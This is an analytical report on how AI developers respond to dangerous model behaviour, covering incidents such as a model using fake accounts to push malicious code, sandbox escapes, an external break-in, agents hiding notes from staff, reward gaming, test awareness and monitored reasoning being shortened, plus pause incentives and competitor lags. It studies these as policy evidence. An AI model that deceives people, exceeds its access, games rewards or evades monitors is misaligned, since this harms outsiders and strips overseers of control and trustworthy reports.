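The comparison also can't show which of OpenAI's repairs worked, because the company changed the training data, the examples and the grading between the two models. This makes the success harder to repeat. OpenAI soon had to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model went beyond the scope of its tasks, so the company evidently did not have a reliable method of repair.

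### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's most serious recent fault became known in July 2026, when AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual hacking safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

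Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, did much better than Mythos 5 in a different test. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted the scenarios in which they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec gives the rate as 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Weakening the sandbox was sensible because a model in a secure one might stay inside only because it can't get out. But Mythos 5.2 still committed some violations, and the test can't show whether it would deceive a stranger on the internet.

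Both companies' figures also use unusually bad models as the baseline. Sol held METR's record for cheating, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI each found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. A new model can appear greatly improved against such a baseline when it has only returned to normal. Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, scored 3.3% in the same sandbox test, which fits this explanation, although it may have benefited from the same training improvements.

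Mythos 5.1, the version in between, also had faults. During outside testing, it exploited a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated low-severity. It was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false. A developer that has repaired one fault therefore still has to test for others, including those it thought it had fixed.

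### When the model suspects a test

Developers confirm a repair by testing the new model, but models increasingly suspect they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one test, the pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

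A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. On LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a more useful figure from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. Awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because without that information nobody can correct the other results for the effect of awareness.

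A rough calculation shows how much could depend on this. Suppose a model keeps its old fault but behaves perfectly whenever it treats the situation as a test, which it does in a share *a* of runs. If the fault appears at rate *f* in the other runs, testers will observe a rate of

(1 − *a*) × *f*.

If *f* is Mythos 5's rate of 39%, the observed rate would fall to 3.1% if *a* were about 92%, but only to about 22% if *a* were 43%. So if awareness affected the sandbox test about as much as it affected Anthropic's audits, most of the improvement would have to come from something else. Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of runs, and if it behaved well in all of them for that reason, the fault might not have been repaired at all. The 43% figure is the better guide because it measures an effect on choices, but all these numbers come from different tests, and Mythos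 5 may have suspected some tests too.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware that they were being evaluated. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

OpenAI has tried to separate the two explanations. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is good evidence that awareness did not produce the improvement, at least in those tasks, but OpenAI could only exclude tasks where a model had written down its suspicion.

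Apollo was more doubtful about its own results. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra said that it was being evaluated in about half of the samples at its highest reasoning effort. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

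Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated AISI's exercise in simulation, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often decided that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model claims to believe that nothing is real.

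Training a model against a detector can teach it to hide the fault, as Yudkowsky warns in point 27. Watching the model in real use avoids the artificial setting, but this is also getting harder. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models, and that Astra sometimes shortened it disproportionately when told that a monitor was reading it. Although Astra misbehaves less than Sol, its developers are less likely to notice when it does.

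### The dangerous valley

A partial repair can leave the world worse off than no repair if it moves a system into a "dangerous valley", where it is safe enough to sell but still too dangerous for society. Suppose a model does serious damage in 30% of its tasks. Hardly anyone will buy it, so it does little harm outside the laboratory. If the developer reduces the rate to 0.1% and customers then give the model 50 million tasks a year, it will cause 50,000 serious incidents annually.

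The expected harm is

*H* = *p* × *n* × *s*,

where *p* is the chance of a failure in each task, *n* is the number of tasks and *s* is the average damage from a failure. A repair lowers *p*, but it can raise *n* by making the product more attractive. It can also raise *s*, because people trust a more reliable system with more important work.

Greater use can cancel an improvement in safety. In OpenAI's coding figures, Astra's rate of serious flags was a little under half of Sol's. If people gave Astra more than about 2.15 times as many comparable tasks as they gave Sol, which can easily happen with a better model, the total number of flagged actions would rise even though each task was safer.

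Developers have the least commercial reason to fix a fault when it harms people who aren't customers. A customer whose files disappear will complain or leave, which gives the developer a reason to fix that fault. But when Mythos 5 attacked strangers in AISI's exercise, it was trying to finish the task it had been given, and a customer who had set that task might have been satisfied with the result. This is why Christiano's observation that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment matters here.

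Rare faults also attract less attention. Testers have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 30% of runs at least once in nine runs, but a fault that occurs in 0.1% of runs can stay hidden through thousands, as in the Heron example. If a rare fault is also catastrophic, nearly every customer will have a good experience with the model until the first disaster, so managers who propose another six months of repairs will have few complaints to point to.

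Partial repairs are still worth making. If use stays the same, a lower fault rate is better, and many faults annoy customers as much as they endanger anyone else. A developer can also limit use while it continues the repair, and widen access only as fast as the fault rate falls. With an improvement like the one from Sol to Astra, comparable work could roughly double before the total number of serious actions passed the old level. That would severely limit a company's best product, and a rival with a similar model might not accept the same limit.

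## Whether developers stop when they find a danger

A developer with a partly repaired model can still decide not to run it. That decision depends largely on how sure the developer is of the danger and how much it would lose by stopping. Developers are seldom sure, because most tests for dangerous capabilities give ambiguous results.

### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model has clearly come close to a capability threshold but nobody can say whether it has passed it. In Anthropic's example, its models passed most of the quick, easy biology tests, so those tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic then supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, and the results were also ambiguous. Even a clear result would have applied to an outdated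 model, because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that models would cross a single line at a time when companies had not yet put anyone in serious danger but governments might listen. He expects Anthropic to spend a long time unable to prove that the risk is either low or high, and fears that a company that stopped during that time would seem to be raising a false alarm.

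Tests of whether AI can do AI research have had a similar problem. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to conclude that the model couldn't easily replace its entry-level researchers. The staff knew the work well, but a survey of 16 people judging their employer's product is weak evidence for such a decision.

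### Why a developer may not declare a threshold crossed

When the evidence of danger is uncertain, managers have to judge whether to pause, and the cost of pausing gives them a reason to decide against it. Karnofsky felt this pressure at Anthropic under the old pledge. Williams and Freund add that outsiders could be misled, because they may take a company's silence about a threshold as evidence that its models are still well below it.

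A simple model shows how strong the incentive can be. Let *p* be the chance, on the evidence so far, that a model is dangerous, *D* the damage it would then do, *s* the share of that damage that would fall on the developer, and *C* the cost of a pause that would prevent it. A developer that considers only its own interests will pause if

*p* × *s* × *D* > *C*.

Suppose a dangerous system would cause $100 billion in damage, the developer would bear 5% of that, and pausing would cost $2 billion. The developer will pause only if it thinks the chance of danger is above 40%. For society as a whole, pausing is worthwhile if the chance is above 2%. If testers can establish only that the chance is between 10% and 30%, the developer will carry on even though it should stop.

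The model may also explain why Anthropic acted on uncertain evidence in 2025. ASL-3 protections were mostly filters and better security, which Anthropic could add at a reasonable cost while still selling its models. If the response costs $200 million instead of $2 billion, the developer in the example will act once the chance of danger passes 4%. The next levels of Anthropic's old policy might have required the long pause that Karnofsky wanted to avoid. A developer is therefore more likely to make an honest finding if the first response its policy requires is fairly cheap.

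A developer can also move the threshold. Anthropic's old policy required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 dropped this threshold and kept a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic made the change in the same month that it had to ask 16 colleagues whether Opus 4.6 was near the lower threshold. It may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed the definition to improve it or because the new one was more convenient.

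The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to keep changing their thresholds, or finding other ways to ignore them, when a model technically crosses one but seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made mostly good release decisions so far. But he wants them to honour their thresholds even when doing so seems silly, because people rushing to release a model will always find a reason to make an exception.

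Most published policies would allow a developer to continue after finding a danger without breaking a promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest, at 34%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and often did not make clear who made the final decision or could veto it. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so competition can't fully explain the low scores. The study covers only written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

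### Shlegeris's argument about escape attempts

In 2024 Buck Shlegeris argued that even catching an AI system trying to escape might not persuade its developer to stop using it. He reasoned that a system able to make a serious attempt would probably also be doing very valuable work, perhaps including much of the developer's own research. Switching it off would also help rivals, whose systems might be no safer.

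In the formula, catching a system misbehaving raises *p*, but never above 100%. If a pause would cost the developer $10 billion and its share of the damage would be only $5 billion, no evidence could make stopping worthwhile for the company itself. The calculation changes if managers believe the system might kill everyone, including them, because they would then share fully in the loss. But they would have to believe this when deciding whether to stop, and the system's value would give them a strong motive to prefer a more innocent explanation of its behavior.

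The obvious policy is to shut down an AI once it is caught, which Shlegeris and a co-author call "catch-then-shut-down" in Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed*. They find it plausible that developers will adopt this policy, and acknowledge that it may sound like an "absurdly weak" thing to ask. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* sets out plans for cases where a developer instead knowingly deploys a scheming model, one that pursues its own aims while hiding them. Even then, it is plausible that the developer would spend a much larger share of its resources on the problem, so the finding could be useful even if it didn't stop the deployment.

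Pausing can also help a developer keep its staff. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that several senior safety staff left the company in 2026, and that Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought even more researchers would have left without OpenAI's August pause. A company that depends on a few hundred scarce specialists can't ignore what they think of it, so a pause may cost it less overall than the sales it loses.

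### From the Hugging Face incident to the release of Astra

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 came fairly close to the situation Shlegeris had imagined. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They also broke into four other services, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). For months beforehand, OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes on a message board that the company's employees didn't know existed. The damage appears to have been limited, according to Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

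*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to examine the incident, attributed the models' behaviour to the pursuit of a high score rather than to a longer-term scheme. Freedom does not seem to have been a goal in itself. The incident was therefore a weaker test of Shlegeris's argument than a deliberate escape would have been. It was probably also easier for OpenAI to respond to, because engineers know roughly how to deal with a model that cheats.

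OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a safer way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. After testing the incident again, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. The models had therefore been running inside the company with less protection than the versions OpenAI gave its customers.

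Astra was not involved in the break-in, but early in August it did very well in several days of hacking and programming tests. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on such targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

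The definition is more exact than a lot of others, but someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during the development of a model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

OpenAI paused all work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements, without waiting for proof of danger, and began to monitor every use of Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also told the US government it planned to delay the release. A rule that applies when a danger can't be excluded is much harder to evade than one that requires proof, because uncertainty then becomes a reason for caution, but it will also produce more false alarms.

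On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause and explained its new monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity for every token, or piece of text, that it produces, and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators that use more computing power. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These checks require roughly 20% extra computing power.

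OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August and formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September. It began to release the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first said that it couldn't rule out the danger.

The evidence had become much stronger in the meantime. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks from known vulnerabilities. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also took control of a computer through a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary account.

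This took 25 days, while the biology question was still open after nine months. Testers can let a model attack real software on an isolated machine and see whether the attack works, but they can't let an amateur try to make a biological weapon. A company that promises to act on proof will therefore act much sooner on hacking than on biology, even if biology is the greater danger.

### What stopped and what continued

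OpenAI never stopped work on AI as a whole, or even all work on Astra.

| Work at OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Paused it for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Held it back until 28 August |
| Work on Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements | Paused it from 7 August, until each activity moved to a safer environment |
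| Some smaller experimental training runs | Was still holding them back on 1 September |
| Other small-scale training and evaluation | Continued it under stricter controls |
| Customer products and other research | Continued them |

Many of these pauses gave OpenAI time for containment. Its engineers isolated the training environments, cut internet connections and extended monitoring. When OpenAI moved Astra's work into the safer environments, it put safety and alignment research first. This order was sensible, though few companies would have had an obvious commercial reason to choose it.

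OpenAI also made its alignment training stricter during the pause. But some of the changes behind Astra's improvement over Sol came in pre-training, so much of the correction must have begun before the pause, which OpenAI used mainly to prepare for any problems the correction had missed.

OpenAI contained the hacking ability that had caused the alarm but did not remove it. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released Astra first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days". At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. The finding delayed the release of a dangerous capability and changed who could use it, but OpenAI still put the model on general sale.

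It is unclear which event caused the training pause. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down. Forlini writes that OpenAI also told reporters the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. But on 1 September OpenAI wrote that the two-week pause had come after that incident, and linked the finding to stricter rules for work on Astra.

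If the incident was the main cause, the pause is weaker evidence that test results make developers stop. By August, OpenAI's models had attacked another company, the press was asking questions and OpenAI's staff were alarmed. A worrying score in a private test creates none of that pressure. The measures of 7 August are better evidence, because OpenAI was acting on an evaluation of a model that had not harmed anyone.

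### What Anthropic did in the same weeks

Anthropic was more confident in public. On 14 August it published a 186-page Risk Report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. But it had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent security incidents.

Anthropic also disclosed that it was making heavy use of an unreleased model, Model 2, for its own coding, for work by agents and to generate data. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to thezvi, it scored 62.8% on Anthropic's measure of how well a model could stand in for its researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it was less confident in its assessment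 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Greater ability and weaker tests would normally call for more caution. Anthropic did give the higher risk rating, but it did not slow development broadly.

The two companies were also looking for different dangers, and what a company counts as a finding depends partly on which dangers it has chosen to name. Anthropic's report covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains. It does not cover hacking by human attackers. The test results that led OpenAI to hold back Astra would therefore not have crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the same kind of ability.

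Two weeks later, on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some work too, so the difference between the companies was smaller than it had seemed. In July, it had learned that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, after an outside evaluator mistakenly left the internet connection open. AISI then reported the separate incident with Mythos 5. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Some of these pauses were probably still in effect when it published the Risk Report. That report covers events only up to 15 July, so the two documents don't directly contradict each other, but readers in mid-August had an incomplete account of what Anthropic was doing.

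Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some training environments to gain time for real-time monitoring and stronger isolation (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Like OpenAI, it used the pause mainly for containment, and most of the training soon resumed.

Two earlier interruptions at Anthropic were more about correcting problems in training. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards, such as writing notes to a "reviewer" in its code even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and put those back only after fixing them. No threshold in its policy required either step. Flawed training also produces a worse product, so Anthropic had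 a commercial reason to act, and it gave up little by doing so.

These measures did not catch everything, partly because people overruled the warnings. Anthropic's automated monitors sometimes flagged a training environment as faulty, but human reviewers dismissed the flag as a false alarm, and the model kept training in it. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the July incidents. An ordinary mistake by a reviewer with a long queue of alerts was enough to let the training continue, without any chief executive deciding to ignore a danger.

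### The developer as its own judge

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a dangerous model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The leaders also have to worry about sales, staff and investors. On 1 September OpenAI announced both that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. So in the company's official record, there was never a day when it had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI deserves credit for tightening its controls on 7 August, before it was sure. But because it also chose the date of the designation, outsiders can't use that date to check whether it kept its promise.

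Outside organisations such as Apollo Research examined parts of the evidence but did not decide when OpenAI could resume. In other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, independent auditors and risk officers help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve companies' frameworks gave internal auditors no role. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior post comparable to a chief risk officer.

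A company that checks itself can miss a lot, as Anthropic did. It began to look for break-ins only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, then reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. In August, while collecting records for METR, it found that the review had missed some runs with internet access, and it identified a fourth incident, from January, in those runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. thezvi asks how confident Anthropic can be that it would notice a more serious problem, given that it noticed none of these at the time.

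Even a promised safeguard may not be running. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were the main part of its response to the uncertain finding of May 2025, but they did not cover contractors' conversations with the models until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this itself in the August report, which is a good argument for such reports, but for nearly a year outsiders had believed the protection was more complete than it was.

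### What a few weeks' pause is worth as evidence

Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public when they paused. OpenAI was also trying to regain ground from Anthropic, and said at Astra's launch that the model surpassed Anthropic's best, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Finding a danger can therefore slow a leading developer for several weeks, even one with strong reasons to hurry. This counts against the most cynical reading of Shlegeris's argument, that developers will ignore whatever they find.

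The expense and delay are harder to judge. OpenAI wrote of great cost and delays to its research, but it had not announced a release date for Astra before 7 August, so outsiders can't tell how much the finding delayed its release. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face incident had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is very little for a company whose planned share sale might value it at a trillion dollars, though it leaves out staff time and the delayed training. The pause also benefited OpenAI in some ways. Nolan observes that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while taking care not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

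OpenAI soon held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. This is in some ways better evidence of restraint than the August pause, because the reason was misalignment and the model had not caused a public disaster. But the decision cost OpenAI less, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework and wants the new version to combine safeguards for training and release. The revision could make the rules stricter, and the Hugging Face incident showed that they covered too little of what models do during training. But a company that rewrites its policy just after a model has reached the highest level can also make sure that the next model doesn't trigger requirements the company finds inconvenient.

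Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the two companies' pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that pauses should be predictable and verifiable, instead of depending on what each company decides at the time. He also thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Freedman expected the length and thoroughness of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

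In August, OpenAI could resume once its engineers had finished a list of tasks, such as isolating the training systems and extending the monitoring. Anthropic was in a similar position. Neither company has shown what it would do about a fault that its engineers didn't understand and couldn't contain. A ten-month repair would take about eleven times as long as the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and its release, and managers might have to start the repair without knowing whether it would work.

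## How long before others build the same thing

A ten-month repair would take longer than almost any lead that researchers have measured recently. Close competitors catch up with the leading developer in a few weeks to about five months, and open-weight models usually take three to ten months. One developer holding back alone can therefore delay a danger for roughly that long, but the estimates vary a great deal with the method used to measure the lead.

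### How to measure a lead

The simplest way to measure a rival's lag is to compare release dates. If a rival releases a model with score *S* on date *D*, and the first leading model to reach *S* came out on date *T*, the lag is *D* − *T*. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the same model with earlier ones on AISI's own hacking tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also compared GLM-5.2 with earlier models.

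| Tester | What it measured | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General ability, on a public index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Separate hacking skills | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

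Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. A model can be good at each step of an attack and still fail to follow a plan through thirty steps. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled in the long attacks because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not keep to a long plan.

Testers also disagree about when two models count as equal. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four months on average. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled results. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

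Public benchmarks tend to make developers who are behind look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. Cheating also inflates some scores. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular caught the model breaking instructions in its tests.

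All these methods measure when a rival reached the leader's old level, but a developer that stops today needs to know when the rival will reach its present one. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. The methods also count from public release, although developers have their models earlier. Anthropic was training Mythos Preview in February, two months before it announced the model. Rivals have unreleased models too, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than the measured one.

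### What it means to be ahead of trend

A trend line can be used to estimate how far ahead a model is before anyone has matched it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can exploit a known flaw, and fits a line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

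If the best models had kept improving at their earlier pace, one as good at exploiting flaws as Mythos Preview would have appeared about seven months later than Mythos Preview did. GPT-5.5 was also ahead of that trend, so the seven months don't measure how far Anthropic's nearest rival was behind.

The result depends heavily on how fast capabilities are improving. AISI estimates the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A model that quadrupled the previous record would be 16 months ahead of the first trend but only about nine months ahead of the second.

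Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend also depends on whose models define it. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi describes Ramez Naam's argument that it broke the trend in general ability for Anthropic's models but not for the industry, because earlier Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed that the comparison meant much.

### The latest estimates

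The lead among the largest American companies is short and changes hands often. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166. In the May study, an eight-point gap corresponded to a lag of four to six months. At that rate, Google was perhaps six to ten weeks behind. A few weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

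The estimates for open-weight models are longer:

| Date of estimate | Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| December 2025 | AISI, from outside data | General | 4 to 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
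| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Most of these figures come from Epoch AI's running list, *Open-weight models*, and the December figure comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It is hard to find a steady trend in them. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability grew slightly. The lag can widen suddenly when a leading company makes a large advance, and one good open-weight release can then close much of it.

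The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the same figures are a fair guide to Chinese developers' lag. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* also cites an estimate of seven months. But a company has its model before it publishes the weights. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but the weights only in November, so its lag was about a month shorter than that of people who downloaded the model.

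A shortage of chips has held China back less than some people expect. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer with a seventh of the leader's computing power would need nearly 22 months to match the leader's training run through better algorithms alone. National totals are a poor guide to any single training run, but the measured lags are so much shorter than 22 months that Chinese developers must be making up the difference in other ways.

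### Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview is the best available case because several groups later tested rival models for the same ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was a step up from earlier ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, against small, weakly protected networks that nobody was defending.

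| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted access to it | |
| 23 April | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 | 16 days |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public | 9 weeks |
| Late August | Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 | Nearly 5 months |
| 3 September | OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra | 5 months |
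| November | Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 7 months |

OpenAI caught up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview after 16 days, 11 weeks or five months, depending on the test. GPT-5.5 looked about as good on several early benchmarks, but Epoch AI explains that some testers had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that other tests were so easy that both models came close to the maximum. On harder tests, the version Anthropic gave its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws. By 23 June OpenAI had improved its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which beat even Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). OpenAI had clearly caught up by September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 171 on Epoch AI's hacking index, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview.

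Open-weight models took longer. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported that in June Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, put them five to seven months behind and thought they could soon match Mythos. He was about right. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August with a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Fable 5. That score is weak evidence, because Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between models near the top. On Epoch AI's broader index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, a little below both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

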